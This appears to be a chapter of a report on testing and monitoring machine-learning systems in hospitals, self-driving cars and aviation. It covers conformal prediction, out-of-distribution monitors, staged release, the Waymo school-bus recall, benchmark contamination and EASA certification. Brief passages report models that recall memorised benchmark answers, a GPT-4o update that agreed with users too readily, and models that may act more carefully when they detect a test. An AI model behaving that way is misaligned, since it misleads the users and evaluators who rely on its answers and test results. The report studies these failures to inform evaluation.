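None of these checks can confirm that the simulation is accurate for a condition with no real examples, which is where developers need it most. Developers can test the simulation on similar conditions and collect a few real cases for comparison, but they still have to extrapolate to some extent. A failure on simulated data is therefore often more useful than a success, because developers can look for the same weakness in real scans. For the unusual cancer, they could train the tool on healthy scans with simulated tumours added, but the hospital would still need real cases to test it. Simulated cases should also be left out of the log used for a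 Good–Turing estimate, because their frequency depends on the developers' choices rather than on which patients come to the hospital.

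## What can be left to checks during use?

The fourth hospital can't find out in advance how well the scan-triage tool detects the unusual cancer, or how it handles conditions that nobody listed. The hospital might still use the tool if other safeguards would catch its mistakes or limit the harm. The tool could pass doubtful scans to a person, a monitor could look for unfamiliar scans, a simple rule could limit the tool's effect, and the hospital could introduce it gradually. Each safeguard can also fail, so each needs its own evidence.

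### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A system abstains when it hands a case to a person without giving an answer. Radiologists at this hospital read every scan anyway, so abstaining here means that someone glances at the scan immediately to decide its place in the queue.

Suppose that 8 of the 10 cancers the tool missed in its original test had scores just below the threshold for flagging, and that 150 healthy scans had scores in the same range. If the tool had abstained on all 158 scans and the person reading them had recognised 6 of the 8 cancers, the two together would have missed 4 of 200 cancers, or 2%. At the fourth hospital, about 829 of every 10,000 scans would fall in that range, and only 4 would show cancer. Someone who sees about 200 healthy scans for every cancer may become less attentive, so the hospital should test the tool and the person together, at the rate of cancers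 they will meet in practice.

A case in Austin, Texas, shows how the human part of a check can fail. In January 2026, a Waymo driverless taxi stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary findings of the US transport accident investigator, the car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, without a crash.

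Abstention also can't prevent mistakes a system makes confidently. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern neural networks were often badly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one network, confidence and accuracy differed by about 17 percentage points on average. Dividing the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen on held-out data, reduced the gap to about 1 point. But in 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues showed that such corrections can stop working when the inputs change, which is when a hospital most needs the tool to abstain.

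### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns a system's scores into a rule for abstaining, with a mathematical guarantee. It works like this:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training (the calibration set).
2. For each case, calculate 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the correct label. A high score means that the system considered the right answer unlikely.
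3. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new case, calculate the same score for every possible label, and output all the labels that score q or less.

For a scan, the output can be "cancer", "healthy", both or neither. The tool passes the last two to a person. The guarantee is

P(the output includes the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

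The guarantee holds if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that all orders of the n + 1 cases are equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to fall at any position among the others, so it has at least a 95% chance of falling within the first 95% of positions. This is true even for a poor system, which will output both labels more often.

The guarantee is only an average over all cases, so with α at 5%, a program that labelled every scan at the fourth hospital healthy would satisfy it. Developers can fix this by calibrating on cancers alone. With 200 cancers and α at 8%, they would use the score at position 185, and on average at most 8% of future cancers would get an output without "cancer" in it. A change in the cancer rate would not affect this limit, but smaller or fainter tumours could.

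The average here is also taken over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. With any one set of 200 cancers, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 12%, and it would exceed 8% a little under half the time. To be 97.5% sure of staying within the target, the developers would have to use position 192, which leaves out 8 of the 200 cancers instead of 15. The exact interval gives the same limit for an ordinary test.

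The 8% could also include every case of the unusual cancer. A separate guarantee for that cancer would need at least 12 calibration cases, because with fewer, the method has to include "cancer" in every output. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman showed in 2014 that such a guarantee is impossible for individual patients without further assumptions, unless the outputs are too broad to be useful.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

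The scan file usually records the scanner model and the patient's age, so a simple program can reject scans outside the operational design domain (ODD). Other unfamiliar features, such as an unexpected implant, may appear only in the image. To detect these, monitors compare each new image with the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection.

Even a monitor that sounds accurate can produce mostly false alarms. If 1 input in 1,000 is novel, and the monitor catches 95% of novel inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, 100,000 inputs give these results:

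| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Only 95 of 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag at most about 1 in 1,000 ordinary inputs. Whether 2% is tolerable depends on how quickly inputs arrive. The fourth hospital would get about three alarms a day, which a radiologist could check in a few minutes. A car that checks ten camera images a second would get a false alarm every two seconds and could not stop for each one.

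Real monitors often catch far fewer than 95% of novel inputs. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 methods. In the largest experiment, the monitors were applied to networks trained to classify skin lesions from images without ink marks or colour charts, and had to flag images that contained them. Most monitors did worse when the ink or chart was a different colour from the lesions. A monitor that compares an image with its nearest neighbours in the training data had an AUC of 0.86 for red ink, which resembles a lesion, but 0.70 for green, purple and black ink.

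This is the opposite of what one would expect, since black ink looks less like a lesion than red ink does. The explanation that Anthony and colleagues offer involves how some monitors measure distance. The Mahalanobis score, for example, is

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is a list of numbers that the network calculates from the image, μ is the average of those lists over the training images, and Σ describes how they vary. A large difference counts for little if the training images already vary a lot in that direction. Colour affected mainly such directions, so a big change in colour hardly raised the score. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap, but finding them required examples of coloured artefacts.

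The change of colour reduced the performance of monitors that use the network's confidence by only 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7.1 for those that use its internal numbers. However, nine of the 13 confidence-based monitors had AUCs below 0.62 for colour charts of any colour, so their AUCs had little room to fall. The missed images also mattered medically, since purple ink reduced the networks' accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9.

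A change of scanner settings is closer to the fourth hospital's situation. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that predict cancer patients' survival from CT scans. Changes in the settings notably reduced the networks' performance, and widely used monitors could fail to detect these changes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that no adjustment will fix these methods. A low-confidence output shows that the network can't choose between the labels it was trained on, but the monitor is supposed to establish whether the input belongs with the training data. The network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter could have done so with high confidence. This objection is serious if the monitor is meant to find unlisted conditions, but it matters less if the aim is to catch mistakes, because an unfamiliar scan that the tool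 reads correctly does no harm. The hospital should therefore ask what share of the tool's errors the monitor catches.

### Safety cages

A safety cage is a simpler component, checked separately, that limits what a learned one can do. In a car, a learned system might choose the speed while the cage brakes whenever the distance to an obstacle falls below

v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the limit is about 26 metres. Engineers can check this rule at every speed, which they can't do for a neural network. But the cage needs the obstacle's position, and if that comes from the same camera network, the cage will miss any obstacle the network misses.

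A hospital using the scan-triage tool could require that no scan wait more than one day longer than it would have without the tool. This would limit the harm from each miss, including misses of the unusual cancer, without anyone having to know which scans the tool got wrong. A hospital with such a rule could reasonably accept weaker evidence about the tool's performance on rare cancers. The rule wouldn't help with a system like IDx-DR, because it gives its result without a doctor reading the image.

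### Release in stages

After the silent run, the hospital could let the tool reorder the scans from one of its four scanners for three months. At 20,000 scans a year, that would be about 1,250 scans, of which 12 or 13 would show cancer. If the tool missed half of these, about six patients would wait longer, each by no more than a day. The hospital could not confirm the 8% target from so few cases, but it could detect a severe failure and see whether staff start to neglect unflagged scans.

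The hospital should write down its conditions for widening or stopping use before each stage, because people who have invested in a tool can usually find a reason to continue. Looking at the results every week and stopping at the first bad one would also stop many good tools by chance. A cumulative sum (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory inspection, deals with this by adding up evidence over time. A simple version for the tool could be:

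- add 10 points for every missed cancer;
- subtract 1 point for every cancer caught, but never go below zero;
- stop and investigate at 35 points.

If the miss rate stays at 5%, this gives a false alarm about once every 1,200 cancers, or every six years. If the miss rate rises to 15%, the score reaches 35 after about 46 cancers on average, or nearly three months.

### When the true outcomes arrive late

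The three-month figure is for a hospital that learns at once which scans showed cancer. When a radiologist finds cancer in a scan the system didn't flag, the hospital learns of the miss within days or weeks, but a cancer that the radiologist also overlooks may take a year to appear. The hospital could keep two scores, a quick one based on radiologists' findings and a slower one based on the cancer registry. Like the archive test, the slower score should cover only scans at least a year old, because some misses in newer scans may not have come to light.

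Staff can monitor the system's inputs, such as the brightness of scans or the ages of patients. Gradual change in the inputs or the results is called drift. A change in the inputs is only a reason to look more closely, since many such changes don't affect accuracy. Accuracy can also fall when the inputs haven't changed. The system can also alter the outcomes used to check it. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the correct alert looks like a false one.

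FDA has treated the monitoring of AI devices in use as an open problem. In 2025 it asked for practical methods, including which measurements to take and what should trigger a response (Yoo and Bailey, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*).

### Approving changes in advance

Once monitoring reveals a weakness, the developers will want to correct it quickly. In the United States, a device maker may need new permission for a significant change, which can delay a repair. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA review certain changes before anybody makes them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan have three parts:

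- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes that the maker intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will manage the data, retrain the system, evaluate its performance and release the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will reduce the risks.

The maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If FDA authorises the device with the plan, the maker can release updates that follow the plan without a new submission for each. The scan-triage company could plan to retrain the tool for new scanner models and to release an update only if it misses at most 33 of 580 new cancers. An update that made the tool look for a different disease would fall outside that plan.

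The FDA approves the procedure before it can see the results, so a weak test in the protocol could let through a series of poor updates. The hospital should ask to be notified of each update and repeat its archive test before accepting the update.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a bus then sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to get out of its way. The feature for making way had existed before, but it caused this behaviour only with the new software.

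The update reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo rolled out a correction between 5 and 17 November, and decided on 2 December to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations from police or other authorities and no collisions.

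Rare faults are hard to find before release. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars met thousands of school buses safely every week. If the numbers were similar in the autumn, 12 citations in seven weeks would be fewer than one per 1,000 encounters, although not every violation leads to a citation. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000.

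Confirming a repair can take longer than finding the fault. Before the correction, there was a citation about every four days. Two weeks without one would have been good evidence that the rate had fallen, but ruling out a rate one-tenth as high would have taken about four months without a citation.

The violations continued, with Austin's school district counting 19 by late November and 23 by late January. Atlanta's schools had counted nine. The January case also shows that the same dangerous behaviour can have more than one cause. Correcting how cars make way for buses would not prevent a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer.

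In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the correction was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

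Something similar happened with roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving in spring 2026 after its cars entered construction zones. It then updated the software and, according to NHTSA, began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. After further incidents in November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways until the company demonstrates effective corrections (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). In both cases, the company's own checks had suggested that the problem was solved.

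### Is this testing on the public?

Critics object that staged release turns the public into test subjects without the consent and prior ethics review that a drug trial requires. A child getting off a school bus, for example, hasn't agreed to take part in a test of a taxi company's software update and gains little from it.

Defenders reply that nobody can learn everything about a system before using it, and that society already accepts some of this risk from newly qualified drivers. RAND argued that delay can also lead to deaths. Human drivers are a poor standard in this case, since five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin during the same stop. But the August update put the same fault into about 3,000 cars at once.

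Defenders of staged release generally attach conditions to it. Earlier tests should give good reason to expect the system will be no more dangerous than what it replaces. Exposure should start small and grow only as the evidence supports it, and any failure should be quick to detect and limited in harm. Many would add that someone other than the developer must be able to stop the trial, as independent monitoring boards can in medicine.

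Waymo met some of these conditions. It detected the fault within weeks and reported no collisions. However, Austin's schools had asked it to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off hours, and on 24 November NHTSA emailed to ask whether it would (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its corrections were sufficient, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025). A pause of a few hours on school days would have caused passengers some inconvenience, but it would have protected the children until there was evidence that the correction worked. The later violations suggest that the schools were right to ask.

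## Can general-purpose models be judged in the same way?

A buyer can judge a general-purpose model in much the same way as a narrow tool, provided the task is narrow and the model stays fixed. These models, of which large language models are the best known, learn from very broad data and then serve many purposes. Suppose a second company offers the fourth hospital a rival tool built on one. It reads each scan together with the referring doctor's letter and flags suspected cancers. The hospital could run the same archive test and again allow at most 33 misses in 580 cancers, because that calculation doesn't depend on how a tool learned. Other checks work less well:

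| Check | Scan-triage tool | Rival tool |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the training data with local conditions | Developers can list missing combinations | The supplier keeps the training data secret |
| Public tests and exams | Useful if the developers never trained on them | Nobody outside the supplier can rule out that the model trained on them |
| Stating the range of inputs | Scanner, age, dose and so on | Doctors can write anything in a letter |
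| Keeping to the tested version | The company changes the tool in occasional updates | The supplier of the underlying model may change it too |

Some suppliers publish their model's parameters, so a hospital can at least keep its own copy. Few publish the training data, so the hospital usually can't use the many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing them with those data.

### Test questions in the training data

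Researchers call a test contaminated if some of its questions were in the training data. Suppose the rival tool misses 5% of the cancers in a public collection of scans, and the model was trained on half of those cancers. If the tool gets all of that half right, it misses 10% of the rest. If the model had seen more than 37.5% of the collection, the tool's miss rate on new cancers would exceed the hospital's 8% limit.

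The best-documented case concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems drawn from real repairs to open-source software. A model solves a problem if its repair passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to question three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem in at least some cases. Anthropic's model reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

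OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), mostly in the hidden tests. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function, while others checked for features that the problem didn't ask for. The full benchmark has 500 problems, so a model with no prior knowledge of the benchmark could hardly score above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

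The two faults made each other worse. When a hidden test requires a name that the problem doesn't state, it rejects good repairs that use other names but accepts one the model remembers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a later version of the software that contained the required name.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Leading models' scores on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that test too. The rise could come from better models, contamination or both, and the scores alone don't show which.

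Contamination doesn't always inflate scores much. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote over 1,000 new school mathematics problems to match a popular public set. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models scored about the same on both sets. Writing new questions is useful even when the old score turns out to be fair, because nobody could have known that without them.

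### Small changes of wording, and changes of model

Two people in an Oxford study described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain to a language model. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues tested for this effect systematically in 2025 by adding typing errors, extra spaces or emotional language to patients' messages. The models recommended self-care roughly 7 to 9% more often, although the medical facts had not changed. A test that uses only one cleanly written version of each message would miss this effect.

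A change of model can have a larger effect. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen and colleagues asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. One reason was that the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step, so a prompt that had worked in March no longer did. The supplier's own checks may not catch such a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model agree with users too readily, though the update had done well in the company's usual tests.

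### Half the time, or nearly always?

Headlines about language models often report what they can do half the time, which is far below any standard for high-stakes use. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve for the chance of success, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time a human takes, h is the 50% time horizon (the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours, but METR's 80% horizon is only a little over an hour. Comparisons are harder for newer models because, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, horizons above 16 hours measured with the same tasks are unreliable.

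The hospital's target requires 92% success. If the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, the formula gives about 12 minutes for 92% and about 20 seconds for 99%. These two figures show how steeply reliability can fall, but they are poor predictions:

- The 12-hour estimate is itself very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours.
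- The curve has only two adjustable numbers. METR (2026) warns that better results on long tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon.
- Longer tasks are not always harder. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes.

"80% success" also has two meanings, according to *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. It can be the chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for its length, which is roughly what METR calculates, or the average chance across tasks of that length. The second gives a shorter horizon because a few very hard tasks pull the average down. The post's title puts the difference at about a factor of ten. A hospital needs the second measure because it can't choose to treat only typical patients.

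METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear goals and automatic scoring, and it expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one to design new tests for AI models. METR's staff judged none of the results of that task useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that scored highest on the institute's index of general capability, met its standard for an employee.

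### Good alone, worse with people

In the Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the British public. They gave each participant written descriptions of a medical problem, such as gallstones or pneumonia, and asked them to name conditions that might explain it and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a health website.

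| | Share that included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole description | 94.9% |
| Model's replies in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left out important details in their first message. When a model's replies included a relevant condition, they often included wrong ones too, and about half of the participants then failed to name a relevant one. The control group was significantly better at naming conditions than the participants who used models. The models alone were right about the level of care in 56.3% of cases, while the people using them were right in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

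Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted how people performed when using the models. Models sometimes scored over 80% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions for which the people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. It named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and it had difficulty with different scenarios.

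This trial tested models from 2024, and current ones have more medical knowledge. The extra knowledge may not help much, because the 2024 models already gave good answers when they had the full description. A better model could still do much better by prompting for missing details, as a doctor would.

Trained users have done better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with access to a language model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. But these were also written cases, with the relevant facts already collected.

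The most encouraging evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits, comparing clinicians who had a tool based on GPT-4o with clinicians who did not. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Patients in that group did not report significantly better recovery. The tool read the clinicians' notes as they wrote them and warned of possible mistakes, so they did not have to decide what to ask it, but Penda still had to actively encourage them to use it. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which supplies the model, so an independent repetition would be useful.

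Together, these trials suggest that how a tool fits into people's work can matter as much as the model. The rival tool is more like Penda's tool than a chatbot, because it reads the scan and letter by itself. The hospital still has to check whether its radiologists respond properly to the flags.

### Does broad training help?

Supporters of general-purpose models argue that broad training leaves fewer conditions unfamiliar. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained an image model, CLIP, on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet and compared it with a conventional network trained only on ImageNet. Both identified 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, but on sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP identified 60.2% correctly and the conventional network 25.2%. The rival tool might have a similar advantage with the unusual cancer, because its model's training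 data probably included textbook descriptions of it, whereas the scan-triage tool had only about 20 examples.

The opposing argument is that broad training makes the remaining failures harder to foresee. CLIP read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, worse than a very simple program that works directly on the pixels. Radford and colleagues found hardly any similar images in its training data. A buyer without access to those data would have had no reason to suspect that a model good at sketches would be poor at digits. In 2024 Lexin Zhou and colleagues found that larger language models solved harder problems but still made mistakes on easy ones, so success on hard problems was weak evidence that a model would succeed on easy ones.

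Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could often tell test conversations from real ones. If a model behaves more carefully during a test, the results will make it look safer than it is in real use.

Both sides can be right, since a model may fail less often and still fail in situations nobody thought to check. Broad training is a good reason to try the rival tool, especially where local examples are scarce, but it doesn't justify a smaller test. The hospital would still need 36 cases of the unusual cancer without a miss to show that the textbook knowledge helps.

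### A test for the rival tool

The hospital should first narrow the task. The tool could accept only adult body scans and a standard referral form, and return only "flag" or "don't flag". If doctors could also ask it about treatment, each kind of question would need its own test.

The hospital then has to keep the model, the prompt and the settings unchanged. This is easiest with a model whose parameters are published, because the hospital can store a copy. Otherwise, the contract should name a dated version and require notice before the supplier changes or retires it. Staff can also run the same hundred scans every week and compare the answers, which may reveal an unannounced change. After any change to the model, prompt or settings, the system has to pass the archive test again.

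Test cases should be new to the model and typical of the hospital's work. Scans from the hospital's private archive meet both conditions unless someone has published or shared them. If the hospital sends them to the supplier's computers, the supplier might train the next version of the model on them. The contract should forbid this, or the hospital should run the tool on its own machines.

The next step is to test the tool with the radiologists who will use it. Some would work with the tool and others without it, and the hospital would compare how quickly and how often each group found the cancers. This would show whether radiologists do better with the tool than without it, which the archive test can't show.

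Finally, the hospital should run each case several times, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the tool misses 5% of cancers on average. It might miss the same 29 of the 580 every time, or it might have a 5% chance of missing any cancer on any run. In the second case, taking the majority of three runs would cut the miss rate to

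3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

In the first case, more runs would change nothing. Real models probably fall between the two cases. On software tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Staff should also rewrite some referral letters in different styles, with abbreviations and typing errors, and count how often the tool's answer changes. Neither kind of repetition adds patients, so the hospital should still count only 580 cancers. Even a perfectly consistent tool may be inaccurate, because it can make the same mistake every time.

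### What EASA expects from a buyer

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper sets out a detailed scheme for bought-in models, but it does not yet cover large language models. An aircraft company that wants to use a bought-in model must first assess whether its intended behaviour, operating conditions, performance and documentation suit the new purpose. The company must also identify functions it doesn't need and prepare to deactivate them. That would be difficult with a language model, which has no separate part for each ability. Restricting the model's inputs and outputs is probably the closest substitute.

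The buyer always has to collect its own test data and test the running model for performance, stability (whether small disturbances change the output) and robustness in adverse conditions. For the way the supplier trained the model, it can rely on the supplier's documents. If those are insufficient, EASA passes these duties to the buyer:

- describing the training environment and recording the results of training;
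- providing generalisation bounds;
- assessing any later changes that made the model smaller or faster;
- showing that the choice of model suits the data and that training gives reproducible results;
- analysing how far the outcome depends on details such as the random starting point.

A buyer could obtain a bound from its own test set. But it can hardly show that training is reproducible without the training data and the means to retrain the model, and retraining a leading language model would be enormously expensive. If the supplier won't provide evidence of reproducibility, the buyer may have no practical way to meet that objective.

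Transfer learning means retraining an existing model for a new task. EASA considers it very useful when data for the new task are scarce, but warns that a model can perform badly outside its original task or conditions. A company that retrains a model has more to prove than one that uses a well-documented model unchanged, because it takes on all the learning objectives itself, as well as the checks on the original model.

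EASA also pays particular attention to which version of a bought-in model and its documents the buyer has used, and it does not currently accept systems that keep learning in operation. If a company wants to use an approved model at another airport, EASA expects new data for the changed conditions and new tests of performance, stability and robustness. The fourth hospital would be wise to ask either of its suppliers for the same.

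## What do aviation and road-vehicle regulators ask for?

Aviation and road-vehicle regulators mostly prescribe how developers should build and check a learning system. None sets a single figure for how well every system must generalise, though EASA, the European aviation regulator, asks each applicant to supply a figure and justify it. EASA is still writing its general rules on machine learning, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants to learn from individual applications first. European authorities approve a self-driving vehicle before its maker can sell it, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

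### Why engineers can't trace what a network has learned

Conventional aircraft software follows the DO-178C standard (ED-12C in Europe). Engineers start with what the software must do, break this into smaller requirements, and write each line of code to meet one of them. They base their tests on the requirements, then check which lines the tests ran. If no test ran a line, either a test is missing or the line does something the requirements don't call for. These checks are good evidence that a program does what its requirements describe and little else.

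A neural network can pass both checks, but passing means very little. The code that runs it is mostly a loop that multiplies inputs by parameters and adds up the products. Every line traces to the requirement to run the network, but what the network has learned is in the parameters, and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement such as "detect gliders". Test coverage is no more informative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test can reach 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Testing the scan-triage tool on one healthy scan would therefore run nearly all its network code without showing whether the tool can recognise a cancer.

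The requirements are also hard to write. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that it may be difficult to describe learned behaviour fully by passing requirements down from a system to its parts. Engineers can require a system to detect aircraft, but they train a network to do it because they can't specify which arrangements of pixels count as an aircraft.

### EASA's W-shaped process

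Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. Down the left side, they divide the requirements into smaller ones until they reach the code. Up the right side, they test each level against the requirements opposite it. EASA adds a second V for data and learning, which turns the diagram into a W. The idea came from EASA's joint work with Daedalean.

Daedalean's own product makes a good example. PilotEye, which it developed with the American avionics maker Avidyne, uses a camera and neural networks to warn pilots of nearby aircraft, birds and parachutes. For a system like this, the process runs as follows:

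| Step | What the developers do | Evidence it yields |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | Decide what the network must detect, how far away and in which conditions | Testable requirements and an operational design domain (ODD) |
| 2. Data management | Collect and label images, and divide them into training, tuning and test sets | Records of where the images came from, and checks on labels, completeness and representativeness |
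| 3. Learning process management | Choose the type of network, the training method and the measures of performance | A training plan, with the generalisation bound that the developers expect to meet |
| 4. Training | Fit the network and choose between versions | Training and tuning results |
| 5. Learning process verification | Run the trained network on test images, including disturbed ones | Measured error, stability and robustness, and a check on the bound |
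| 6. Model implementation | Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer | A record of each conversion and of its effect on performance |
| 7. Inference model verification | Repeat the tests on the converted network | Results for the version that will fly |
| 8. Data and learning verification | Have people who didn't do the work check it | Confirmation that the developers handled the data as planned |
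| 9. Requirements verification | Test the network against its original requirements | A result for each requirement in step 1 |

Only the tests in steps 5, 7 and 9 measure how well the network generalises. Most of the other evidence shows whether those measurements can be trusted. For example, if some test images had also been in the training set, the test score would look good and only the data records would reveal the mistake. Repeating the tests in step 7 is important because developers often round a network's parameters to fit it onto a small computer. PilotEye must recognise objects that cover only a few pixels, so even slight rounding could matter.

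In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, describes some of this work. The company divides the world into regions and collects images over different kinds of terrain, including deserts and mountains, in Europe and the United States. It verifies the network on a separate data set and then locks it. How much this verification shows about the network's performance in a new region depends on how the company separated the data. If the test images come from the same regions as the training images, the test is internal, like the scan-triage tool's original test.

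The whole process depends on the ODD from step 1, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) criticises EASA for giving developers no further guidance on how to define one. EASA also leaves the size of the generalisation bound in Objective LM-04 to the applicant, so a company could follow every step and still end up with a bound too weak to be useful. The regulator would then have to decide whether the rest of the evidence made up for it.

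### Stricter demands for worse failures

Aviation engineers give each piece of software an assurance level based on the worst failure it could contribute to. Higher levels require more evidence, and more of the checks must be independent. The number of objectives in DO-178C shows how the work increases for conventional software:

| Worst failure | Level | Objectives in DO-178C | Does EASA accept machine learning yet? |
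|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | No |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | No |
| Major | C | 62 | Yes |
| Minor | D | 26 | Yes |

The last column reflects EASA's initial policy, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it. EASA also limits applicants to supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) that finishes before the system goes into use. A company can't get a lower level for a network just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

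Excluding levels A and B restricts machine learning to functions where testing can still provide much of the evidence. EASA's limit for major failures is about one per 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without a failure would support that rate. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, would take about a year to fly those hours. The limit for hazardous failures is a hundred times stricter, so the same fleet would need about a century. A company could carry out the year-long test, though EASA doesn't prescribe it and a change to the network could mean starting again.

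EASA also suggests that an AI tool aviation organisations use in their own work may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. The scan-triage tool would not clearly qualify for this exemption, because although radiologists read every scan, nobody checks immediately whether an unflagged scan should have gone to the front of the queue.

### What is already in force in Europe?

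EASA can approve a learning system under existing law by attaching special conditions to an individual application, which it bases on its concept paper. The general rules are unfinished:

| Document | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | In use as guidance, not binding |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 (10 November 2025) | Comments closed in March 2026; no decision by September |
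| Second proposal, for particular areas of aviation | Due in 2026; still to come in September |
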